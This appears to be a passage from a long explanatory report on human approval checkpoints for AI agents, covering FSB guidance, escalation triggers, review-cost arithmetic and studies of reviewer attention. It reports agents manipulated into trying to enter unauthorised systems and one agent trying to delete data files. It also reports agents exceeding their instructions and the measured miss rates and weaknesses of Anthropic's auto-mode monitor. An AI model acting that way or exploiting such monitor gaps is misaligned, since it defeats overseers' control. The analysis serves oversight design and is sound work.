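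| Kill switch | People can halt the system or restrict what it does |
| Contestability | People affected by an output can appeal |

These meanings don't quite match the European Commission's, in which a human on the loop monitors the system while it acts. In the FSB's example, a chatbot handles customers alone and alerts a person only when it detects frustration or receives too many requests, so nobody needs to watch the other conversations. By the FSB's definition, version D has a human on the loop for all 1,000 invoices, even though no one looks at 950 of them. A bank that tells its supervisor it has "a human on the loop" should therefore also explain whether that person sees the routine cases.

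Where agents execute financial transactions, especially with customers' money, the draft suggests human approval or dual authorisation (approval by two people) above a certain value, and an audit trail. It also mentions denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute each transaction. For a bank that runs version D, a value limit would leave most payments automatic, while denying direct access would turn the system into something like version C. The FSB presents both measures as options for the bank.

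A bank can also limit where agents work. In one of the draft's examples, an institution tries a few agents on simple operational tasks that don't involve financial accounts, customers or legal or regulatory compliance. Staff repeatedly test the agents on every permitted task and try to force them into forbidden actions, such as attempting to access financial accounts. These limits do more for safety than any label would, but they also rule out much of the work a bank might want an agent to do.

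### What changed in the final text

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. It still has 12 voluntary practices, with additions on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risks, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). One case study describes tests at a large life insurance company in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

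The June draft listed approval among the steps that some institutions take. A bank might specify that certain actions, such as high-risk ones or steps outside the agent's original scope, are prohibited or need approval at suitable checkpoints. The final text is firmer and, according to the broadcaster CNA, calls on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. It also describes more intensive oversight as critical in higher-risk uses, CNA reports.

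This change matters mainly because a policy that "high-risk actions need approval" doesn't specify which actions those are, whereas someone can compare a list of triggers with the agent's record to check that it stopped each time. But the bank still writes the list, so a bank with only a few undemanding triggers could claim to follow the practice.

InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) also reports that the final version ties the intensity of oversight to a use's importance and risk, and to the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability. The draft's tenth practice already listed these five factors, so the approval conditions are more novel.

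The best-known change concerns the phrase "synthetic employees". The draft suggested that institutions adapt their human resources controls and processes to treat agents this way as their use grows. The idea has a reasonable basis, since banks already know how to give a new employee an identity, limited access rights, a manager and a spending limit, and how to withdraw all of these when the person leaves. An agent needs similar controls, and a bank that reuses existing procedures is less likely to forget one of them.

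JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, from July 2026, rejected the phrase but accepted that some methods of tracing an agent's actions may resemble controls on employees. It said firms should concentrate on the capabilities they need for attribution, accountability and oversight. It also proposed that an identifiable person be accountable for each agentic system, its approved use, its controls, and the material decisions or actions taken through it. Calling the agent an employee obscures that person's accountability, since software can't answer for a mistake, an objection Simon Willison also raised.

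The FSB removed the phrase. The final text instead advises firms to recognise that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret predefined goals in unexpected ways. Unlike the bank's objection, this one concerns how agents behave more than who is responsible for them. A manager who tells an employee to "settle every invoice we owe this week" can expect questions about a strange one. An agent might instead treat an unexplained €200 charge as an obstacle to the goal and pay it. Spending limits designed for people rely on some common sense, which an agent may lack.

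PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. An agent can gain full access to a payment system between two tasks, whereas an employee changes more gradually, with experience. A bank would therefore have to review its approval triggers whenever it gives an agent a new tool.

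In its response, JPMorgan Chase proposed "escalation boundaries", points at which an agent should stop, ask for confirmation or defer to a person. These would depend on an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and external impact, which is close to what the FSB adopted. The bank also argued that human review has practical limits when several agents work together, and that oversight need not always mean intervening in real time. For lower-risk systems, it said periodic human review or spot checks might be enough. The FSB cited feedback as one reason for its changes, along with growing interest in agents and their distinct risks, but that doesn't show which response persuaded it.

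### Definitions from the US, the OECD and China

Some official texts define terms without imposing oversight duties. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public for information about the security of AI agents. Its notice describes an *AI agent system* as at least one generative AI model with surrounding software that gives it tools to take a range of discretionary actions. The request focuses on systems that can cause lasting changes outside themselves.

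NIST's definition is close to the engineers' definitions but adds a condition about effects. "Discretionary" means that the model has some choice, so only versions C, D and E qualify. Version C is included even though an employee approves every payment, because the definition separates what a system is from how closely people supervise it. The FSB's glossary does not make this separation. NIST's definition gives little guidance on how much discretion is enough, such as whether the small amount involved in routing invoices down one of three paths would count.

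The OECD's paper on the conceptual foundations of agentic AI, also from 2026, compares existing definitions of "AI agent" and "agentic AI" and relates them to the OECD's definition of an AI system. The paper is written for policymakers and imposes no requirements on firms. Its approach supports the EU's decision to include agents in a broader category, because an agent has the features of an AI system to a greater degree.

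China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, define a related term, generative AI technology, as models and related techniques that can generate content such as text, images, audio or video. The definition does not depend on whether a system can also take actions, such as sending a payment. Many of the duties in the measures concern illegal content and the handling of training data. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they would not cover an agent that a company uses only internally to pay invoices.

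### The best case for each approach

The strongest reason for fitting agents into existing law is that a harmful decision, such as rejecting a job applicant, does the same harm whether a model chose its own steps or followed a fixed script. If the law depended on the word "agent", an employer could escape it by redesigning its software as a "workflow", and courts would have to resolve the disagreements described in the earlier sections. A broad category avoids both problems. Existing law also gives people enforceable rights, including the right to bring a human into a decision about them.

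A weakness of the GDPR and the AI Act is that legislators had decisions and products in mind more than long chains of actions. The GDPR covers an agent's rejection of a candidate but has no specific rule on which of the twenty steps before it a person should approve. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems depend on a purpose that a general agent may lack.

Guidance can deal with those steps directly. The FSB can suggest two approvals for payments above a certain value, and the IMDA can single out messages that nobody can recall once they are sent. Both can also change their guidance quickly. Singapore revised its framework after four months, and the FSB took about as long to replace the term "synthetic employees". The EU, by contrast, has postponed its high-risk rules, and agents may be quite different by the time those rules apply. An imprecise definition also does less damage in guidance,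 because no one's legal rights depend on it.

Guidance can't compel a firm to pay for reviewers if it would rather save the money, and a person harmed by an agent usually can't sue a bank for ignoring recommended practices. Guidance is most useful as a supplement to law. A European bank that uses an agent to assess loan applicants must comply with the GDPR now and with Article 14 of the EU AI Act from December 2027, and it can use the FSB's practices to decide which steps need a person's approval.

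| Body | Term defined | What makes a system count | What people must do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | AI system | Some autonomy; infers how to generate outputs | For high-risk uses, be able to monitor, override and stop it | Yes; high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, GDPR | Solely automated decision | No meaningful human part in a decision with significant effects | Intervene on request where the decision rests on a contract or consent | Yes |
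| UK, data protection law | Solely automated decision | No meaningful human involvement | Intervene on request in significant decisions | Yes |
| Singapore, IMDA | Agentic AI | Plans and executes sequences of actions towards a user's goal | Approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions; remain accountable | No |
| FSB, June 2026 draft | Agentic AI | Autonomously performs complex, extended tasks, often with limited oversight | Oversee in proportion to risk; approve certain actions at checkpoints | No |
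| FSB, October 2026 final text | Agentic AI | Guidance addresses agents that may act unpredictably or beyond intended limits | Set clear approval triggers; oversee higher-risk uses more closely | No |
| US, NIST | AI agent system | A generative model with tools for discretionary actions | Nothing; the notice requests information | No |
| OECD | AI agent; agentic AI | Compares existing definitions | Nothing | No |
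| China, Interim Measures | Generative AI technology | Can generate text, images, audio, video or other content | Providers must deal with illegal content; no general approval of actions | Yes, for public services |

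## How human checkpoints and exception triggers work

A bank that follows the FSB's advice to set approval triggers still has to build them into its software. Checkpoints and exception triggers use the same mechanism, except that a trigger first tests a condition.

### From a proposed payment to a decision

Suppose version D of the invoice software, in which the model chooses the steps and a person sees only exceptions, is about to pay a supplier €5,200. The software handles the payment as follows:

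1. The model proposes an action, in this case a payment of €5,200 to a particular account.
2. The program tests the proposal against its conditions, such as whether the amount differs from the order.
3. If a condition is met, the program pauses the run and saves the history, the proposed payment and the reason for the pause.
4. An employee receives the case.
5. The employee approves the payment, edits it or refuses it.
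6. The program loads the saved history and continues from there, or closes the case.

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, part of the documentation for its agent-building software, describes nearly the same sequence. Developers can require approval for every use of a tool, or write a short function that checks the details of each call to decide whether it needs approval. In OpenAI's sample program, the agent can look up the weather in Oakland without approval but needs it for San Francisco. The invoice firm would check the amount and the bank details instead. The saved state can be stored in a file or a database, so the program doesn't have to keep running while it waits for the employee.

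The run can continue after a refusal. The employee can refuse the €5,200 payment with a message that the €200 freight charge isn't due. The model receives the message as input and may then propose €5,000, which matches the order and goes out without another review. That is convenient only if the employee had no other concerns, such as doubts about the supplier.

OpenAI's software can also apply one answer to every later use of the same tool in that run. This does little harm when a run pays a single invoice, but if one run pays the whole month's invoices, approving the first payment this way also approves all the others, whatever their amounts.

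OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that in a multi-agent system, input checks run only for the first agent in the chain, and output checks only for the agent that gives the final answer. In version E, an agent in the middle could send a payment without triggering either check. OpenAI therefore recommends putting the check next to the tool that has the effect, in this case the payment tool, so that it applies whichever agent calls the tool.

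### Late answers and missing answers

A pause for approval can last for days, and the facts may change during it. Suppose the model proposes a payment on Thursday, an employee pays the same invoice by hand on Friday, and a colleague approves the proposal on Monday. Unless the program checks the accounts again, it will pay the supplier a second time. LangChain advises developers to reread prices, stock levels and similar facts after a long pause, before the action takes effect.

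When a run resumes in LangChain's software, the interrupted step starts again from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs a second time. If the step emails a supplier and then asks for approval, the supplier receives the email twice. LangChain suggests placing such actions after the pause, or writing them so that repeating them changes nothing. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with each saved run so that, if the software changes during the wait, the matching version can finish it.

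If nobody answers, LangChain's software waits indefinitely. AWS Step Functions, Amazon's cloud service for running multi-step processes, lets developers set a time limit, after which it records that the task has timed out. The blog AWS Fundamentals points out that without a limit, the process can stay stuck on the same step for up to a year.

A firm that sets a time limit on reviews must also decide what happens when one expires. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed", meaning that the action is blocked if the review times out. Under FSI-AgentGov's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Trigger Definitions* (2026), an unofficial framework for financial firms, an overdue case first goes to a backup reviewer, and a supervisor is notified. Outside business hours, the software tries a list of people on call. If none of them is available, it blocks the action and tells the user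 to try again later.

Failing closed suits most payments, because paying late costs less than paying a thief. But if an agent proposes to freeze a stolen company card at two in the morning, blocking the action until someone wakes up lets the thief keep spending. The firm should therefore choose the default for each action by comparing the harm from a wrong action with the harm from a delay.

### Conditions that send a case to a person

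Most triggers test for one of six conditions, and each has a characteristic weakness.

| Condition | Example at the invoice firm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| High value | Payment above €1,000 | Many small wrong payments |
| Irreversibility | Transfer that the bank can't recall | Reversible mistakes that nobody notices |
| Scope | Message to someone other than the supplier | Mistakes within the permitted task |
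| Low confidence | Model rates its reading of the amount below 90% | Confident mistakes |
| Conflicting data | Invoice and order show different amounts | Two records with the same error |
| Repeated failure | Third failed attempt to find the order | A wrong match at the first attempt |

OpenAI's guide to building agents gives two main reasons to bring in a person. The first is repeated failure. The developer limits the number of retries or actions, and the case goes to a person when the agent exceeds the limit, for instance after several failed attempts to understand a customer. The second is a high-risk action, meaning one that is sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes, such as cancelling a customer's order, authorising a large refund or making a payment. OpenAI recommends oversight of these actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", so a firm that follows the guide may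 start with version C and later move to version D.

JPMorgan Chase's response to the FSB bases escalation boundaries on the action more than on the agent's record. The boundaries can sort actions into those that are prohibited outright, those that need approval from one or two people, and those that need additional controls. At the invoice firm, the agent might never be allowed to change a supplier's bank details. A payment to a new supplier could need approval from two employees, while an email to an existing supplier could need only an automatic scan for confidential data. Prohibiting an action has an advantage over requiring approval here, because a tired employee can't approve it without checking.

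JPMorgan Chase separately suggests practices for firms to consider when planning for failure. An agent should recognise when a system it depends on is unavailable or unreliable, and avoid retries that make matters worse. It should also be able to pause, return to a known safe state, hand the work to a person or another process, or stop without losing data. The bank says that many of these practices are still new and not yet in uniform use.

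Under FSI-AgentGov, a transaction above $25,000 needs a supervisor's review within 30 minutes, and every wire transfer goes to the treasury department whatever its size. If the agent's confidence falls below 0.7, a person checks the answer, and below 0.5 the software blocks it and passes the customer to a specialist. An auditor can check that the software followed these rules, but the document doesn't show how the numbers were chosen.

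### What sets off the trigger: code, the model or a monitor

How well a condition works depends on what tests it. A value limit in program code applies to every payment, regardless of the model's confidence. Code can also compare the account number with the supplier's record more reliably than a tired employee can. But it catches only the problems a programmer anticipated.

Code also depends on the data it receives. If the model misreads €5,200 as €520, a rule for payments above €1,000 doesn't apply. The firm then pays too little, but if the model misread €520 as €5,200 on an account with no order to compare, the firm could lose money. The rule is safer if the code takes at least one figure from a source the model didn't produce, such as the order database.

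Developers can instead tell the model to ask for help when it is unsure. This covers strange cases that no rule anticipates, such as an invoice with a threatening note attached. But the model decides when to ask using the same judgment that the person is supposed to supervise. If it overlooks the express-delivery condition in the supplier's email, it wrongly proposes to pay the extra €200 and doesn't ask the employee, because the invoice seems to be in order.

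DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested how eight models decide when to escalate to a person. The models predicted outcomes from real records, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, then either acted on the prediction or passed the decision to a person. To separate a model's caution from its knowledge of its own accuracy, the researchers usually told it how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

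For GPT-5-mini this threshold was 53%, so it usually acted even when it was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. For Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100%, so the fitted line predicted that the model would ask for help more than half the time even at perfect accuracy. If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking for help, the best threshold is 75%. A model's size didn't predict its threshold, so a firm that upgrades its model may change how many cases reach its employees without changing any rules.

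The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also unreliable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred these estimates from how often each model asked for help when it wasn't given its accuracy figure. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

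After fine-tuning on worked examples of the cost calculation, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, made the right choice almost every time, even on a type of task missing from its training. But the prompts still stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. When the researchers removed that figure, the model generated its own estimate, usually too high, and its score fell to about 84%. The training had taught it to use a stated accuracy figure but not to estimate one reliably, and invoices don't come with such a figure. The tests covered only yes-or-no predictions and a few models. Newer models may estimate their own accuracy better, but a firm would need to measure this before relying on it.

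A separate monitor avoids some of this circularity. The non-profit Partnership on AI uses the term "real-time failure detection" for automated systems that track an agent's behaviour, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or call a person. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes one such system, a prototype at the self-driving technology company Nuro. A small model approved the routine 90% of a coding agent's actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person through Slack.

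Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives more detail about a monitor for its coding agent, Claude Code. The monitor is a second model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the monitor to a bad decision. This filtering also means that the monitor sometimes lacks context. If the agent proposes to cancel a job, for example, the monitor can't tell whether the job's number came from a search or the agent made it up.

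The monitor first runs a quick yes-or-no check, then reasons at length only about the actions that the check flags. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in a test on 52 real cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true two-stage rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

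When the monitor blocks an action, the agent first receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. Only after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, does the software stop the agent and alert the user, or end the process if no user is available. This limits the disruption from false alarms, but it gives a misbehaving agent several attempts. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the monitor, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of the first three succeeded. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since the monitor may misclassify similar actions in the same way.

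For payments, the firm should set hard limits in code and use the model's uncertainty and the monitor's alerts to add cases to the employee's review list, never to remove them. An overconfident model can then fail to add a case, but it can't cancel a review that the code requires.

### When a review is worth its cost

Sending every case to a person is safe only if the firm can afford it and the person stays attentive. A short calculation shows when a review pays. Let

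- p be the chance that the proposed payment is wrong,
- d the share of wrong payments that the reviewer catches,
- L the loss if a wrong payment goes out, and
- c the cost of one review.

Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the firm spends c and still loses L when the payment is wrong and the reviewer misses the error, which has a probability of p × (1 − d). The review is worthwhile if

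c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c.

Suppose a review takes six minutes of an employee's time at €40 an hour, so c = €4. The employee catches 70% of errors (d = 0.7), and 2% of payments are wrong (p = 0.02). A review is then worth its cost when the possible loss exceeds 4 / (0.02 × 0.7), or about €286. If a better model reduces the error rate to 0.1%, the threshold rises to about €5,714.

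OpenAI's advice to relax oversight as confidence grows is sound to that extent, but the firm has to measure the improvement. Suppose employees carefully check 1,000 payments and find no errors. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, and at that rate reviewing a payment is worth the cost only above about €1,905. A month with no errors found therefore doesn't justify a limit of €5,714.

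Researchers have derived similar rules. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's version, a model should ask for help when its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L. This is the same rule with d = 1, since they assume the person is always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, allows for an imperfect reviewer, a stronger model that is right with probability q. After finishing its work, the weaker model should hand over if its chance of being right is below q − c/L. If the reviewer catches a share d of the errors and never spoils a correct answer, then q = 1 − p × (1 − d), and the condition again becomes p × d × L > c. Shaikh also proves a limit on how much loss a wrong estimate of the chance of success can add, and concludes that improving the estimate matters more than refining the rule.

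The loss L can be smaller than the payment. If the firm normally recovers 80% of a wrong payment, a €1,000 mistake costs only €200, plus the effort of getting the money back. Ignoring that effort, the limit in the first example rises from €286 to about €1,429. A payment to a thief is usually gone for good, so a change of bank details deserves review at a much lower amount than a small difference in price.

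The rule therefore accounts for irreversibility through L, but many designs also make it a separate trigger. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends calling a person if the chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. This sends an irreversible €10 payment to an employee, which wastes time because, at an error rate of 2%, a €4 review would prevent an average loss of only 14 cents. Treating irreversibility as a separate trigger makes more sense when nobody can estimate the loss in money, as when the agent is about to send one supplier's confidential prices to another.

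Reviewers also refuse payments that are correct. If they refuse a share f of the correct payments, and each refusal costs F in late fees and apologies, a review is worthwhile only if

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F.

With f = 1% and F = €50, wrong refusals add 49 cents to the average review, which raises the limit from €286 to about €321. Most reviews of correct payments end in approval and waste only the employee's time. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, counts this time as a separate cost, valued at the reviewers' hourly rate, when it sets the threshold for human review.

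The calculation also shows when to require two reviewers. If each catches 70% of errors independently, together they catch 91%. The second review costs another €4 but adds only 21 percentage points, so at an error rate of 2% it is worth the cost only for payments above about €952. If the second reviewer can see that a colleague has already approved the payment, they may look less closely, which would raise the threshold.

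### A trigger that flags 100 of 1,000 invoices

In practice, p varies from invoice to invoice, and a good trigger selects those where it is high. Suppose the firm widens its triggers to flag 100 of the month's 1,000 invoices instead of 50. Of the 1,000, 20 are wrong, and 15 of those are flagged. The employee still catches 70% of the errors in the invoices they review.

| | No review | Review the 100 flagged | Review all 1,000 |
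|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoices the employee sees | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Wrong payments stopped, on average | 0 | 10.5 | 14 |
| Wrong payments sent, on average | 20 | 9.5 | 6 |
| Cost of review | €0 | €400 | €4,000 |

The trigger gives the firm three quarters of the benefit of a full review for a tenth of the cost. Reviewing the flagged invoices costs about €38 on average for each wrong payment stopped. Reviewing the other 900 costs €3,600 and stops only 3.5 more wrong payments, or about €1,029 each. In each group, a review pays if a wrong payment would lose the firm more than that group's figure. A trigger for suspicious cases and a value limit therefore work better together than either does alone. The firm should review nearly every flagged invoice, and any unflagged one that could lose it more than about €1,029.

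Of the 9.5 wrong payments that still go out, the employee approves 4.5 and never sees the other five, because the trigger doesn't flag them. Even an employee who caught every flagged error would stop only 15 of the 20, so the firm also has to sample unflagged invoices to find out what its trigger misses.

The better a trigger is at flagging errors, the smaller the share of flagged cases a good reviewer will approve. FSI-AgentGov sets a target of more than 90% approvals among reviewed cases. An employee who caught every error in this example would approve only 85 of the 100 flagged invoices, and could meet the target only by missing more than a third of the errors. JPMorgan Chase more sensibly suggests studying patterns of approval, modification and override for signs of rubber-stamping.

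The table assumes that d stays at 0.7 whether the employee reviews 100 invoices or 1,000, which is doubtful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automated check caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's tests.

### Errors over twenty steps

The error rate in the rule belongs to the final payment, not to a single step. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to settle an invoice, each with an independent 1% chance of an error that spoils the result. The chance of at least one is

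1 − 0.99^20 = 18.2%.

A firm that used the 1% figure for the payment would review it only if the possible loss exceeded about €571. With the correct figure of 18.2%, a review is worth its cost when the possible loss exceeds about €31.

The employee can also review the work earlier. With a single review at the end that catches 70% of errors, about 5.5% of payments are still wrong. If the employee also reviews the work after step 10 and corrects 70% of the errors made so far, about 3.6% are wrong. The extra review costs €4, so it is worth doing if the possible loss exceeds about €220.

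The benefit of the earlier review may be larger than this, because an early mistake is often easier to find before other steps build on it. By step 20, three records may list the freight charge as "confirmed" despite the overlooked condition in the supplier's email. An early review can also prevent mistaken actions that happen before the payment review, such as a message to the supplier at step 12 that accepts the charge.

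## Whether people at checkpoints exercise control: the evidence

A checkpoint gives the invoice firm control over its payments only if the employee notices when a payment is wrong. Researchers and companies disagree about how to make that likely. Some want a person to approve each action before it takes effect, as in version C. Others want the system to act on its own while a person supervises and handles exceptions, as in version D.

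### The case for each arrangement

Approving each action gives a person the chance to stop a mistake before it happens. If an employee refuses a mistaken payment, the money never leaves the account, whereas a supervisor who notices it an hour later has to try to get the money back. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, warns that users may regain control only after a consequential action has begun or finished, and that an attempt to stop the agent may fail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after doing something irreversible.

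Approval can also catch problems that nobody predicted. In version D, a wrong payment that meets none of the triggers goes out unseen, while the employee in version C has a chance of spotting it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cites earlier research in which users preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, because an early error could force them to start again.

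Supporters of supervision by exception start from the limits of human attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents produce more than people can review. Reviewers who face repeated requests become less careful until they approve by reflex, and they may eventually lose the skills they need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing a machine itself erodes the abilities that oversight requires, so people are least prepared for the rare, difficult cases where they are needed most. The technologist Rob Price said "Humans are lazy" at the London conference reported by Mondaq.

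Anthropic bases a policy argument on this. In a passage quoted on jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, it says that requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It prefers to focus on whether people are in a position to oversee the agent effectively. Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it sells agents that are more useful when nobody interrupts them, but the claim about attention can be checked.

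At the invoice firm, an employee who reviews only the 100 flagged invoices and catches 70% of the errors among them stops an average of 10.5 of the month's 20 wrong payments. To stop as many by reviewing all 1,000 invoices, the employee would have to catch 52.5% of the errors. Reviewing every invoice therefore gives more control only if the employee still catches more than that share under the extra load.

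*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the same trade-off for coding agents. If the reviewer tires, the safest policy in the model is to ask them about only some of the agent's actions. The model used real scored data but no human reviewers, so it shows that this can happen but not how quickly people tire.

### How people use approvals in practice

Many deployed agents take only a few steps without a person. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed practitioners and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Among the 60 systems with an answer, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which used structured workflows with the sequence of tasks largely set in advance.

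In one deployment described in the interviews, an agent recommends how to fix a technical fault and engineers carry out the fix, which keeps a person in the loop. Other deployments are closer to supervision by exception. A model scores its confidence in each answer, low-confidence answers go to experts, and the team also checks a random sample of the rest.

The survey has clear limits. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents mostly through events and networks for people who build agents, and collected the data between April and November 2025. Agents have since become able to work for much longer on one instruction. The researchers don't treat the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. A step count also doesn't measure the quality of the intervention, since a person who clicks "approve" after step four without reading anything counts the same as one who reads everything.

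More data is available on coding agents, whose users often stop approving each step as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

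Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Feng and colleagues' terms, users move from approver towards observer. That is plausible, but The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so part of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to their taste. People who disliked working this way may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

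Interruptions are hard to interpret. *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (gu-log, 2026) reports that the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This could have happened because the model improved or because staff stopped watching.

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to jc-aiwiki. People who supervise by exception therefore get some help from the agent in deciding when to step in, but much of their involvement depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty, which the models tested by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did poorly.

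Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic post. By June, 62% of users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw, either by turning permission checks off at some point or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

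Smaller studies of other tools and users suggest similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed an agent's changes step by step, and one interviewee admitted approving requests without much thought when in a rush. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits before a usability test. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. A sample of 16 people recruited through department mailing lists and LinkedIn can't show how common this is, though few people are likely to exaggerate their own carelessness.

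Review can also fail for reasons other than inattention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on users' files and found that missing or inadequate review by the user contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompting. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, so a few reports fall into both groups. For example, a prompt may show only a short command to run a script, and not the harmful code inside it. These figures can't show how often review works, because people seldom report an accident that a prompt prevented, but they do show that a user can read every word of a prompt and still have no basis for a decision.

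*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds this to be typical. The most common prompts in products show a raw command on a single line, while richer presentations, such as a plan or a before-and-after comparison of a file, are used for other kinds of approval. People seem to respond to the difference. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, since people have opinions about a plan that they don't have about a file search, but it is still hard to argue that these users are unable to refuse.

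*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a person who approves a plan can't catch low-level errors in carrying it out. An employee who approves "pay the five invoices due on Friday" may judge the plan well and still miss a wrong digit in an account number, so the firm needs code to catch such errors.

### When agents produce more than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines review as volume grew at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that have been accepted, normally after review by colleagues. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

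The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then its developers were producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%, while people still approved about half without comment.

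Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers therefore did more work, including more reviews with comments, but couldn't keep up. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while roughly doubling the number approved without comment. Such an approval isn't necessarily careless, because good code may need no comment, but it is hard to believe that the extra code needed none.

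Automated reviewers filled much of the gap, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues caution that many defects don't lead to reversals, and that the reversal rate is a poor guide to whether anyone can maintain the code in five years. The trends in review also come from a single company that gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools, and other factors may have contributed to them.

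The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. The review rate fell below 30% for a group with stronger signs of automation, whom the study calls "fleet operators". But that group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written code, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

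*On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code had theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. One would expect the opposite if reviewers concentrated on the riskiest cases.

### Experiments on attention and judgment

Records of ordinary work can't show how many errors reviewers missed, because nobody knows how many there were. Anthropic avoided this problem in its August 2026 study by planting an error. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but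 not what the test measured.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's automated check, the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's published figures allow a fuller comparison:

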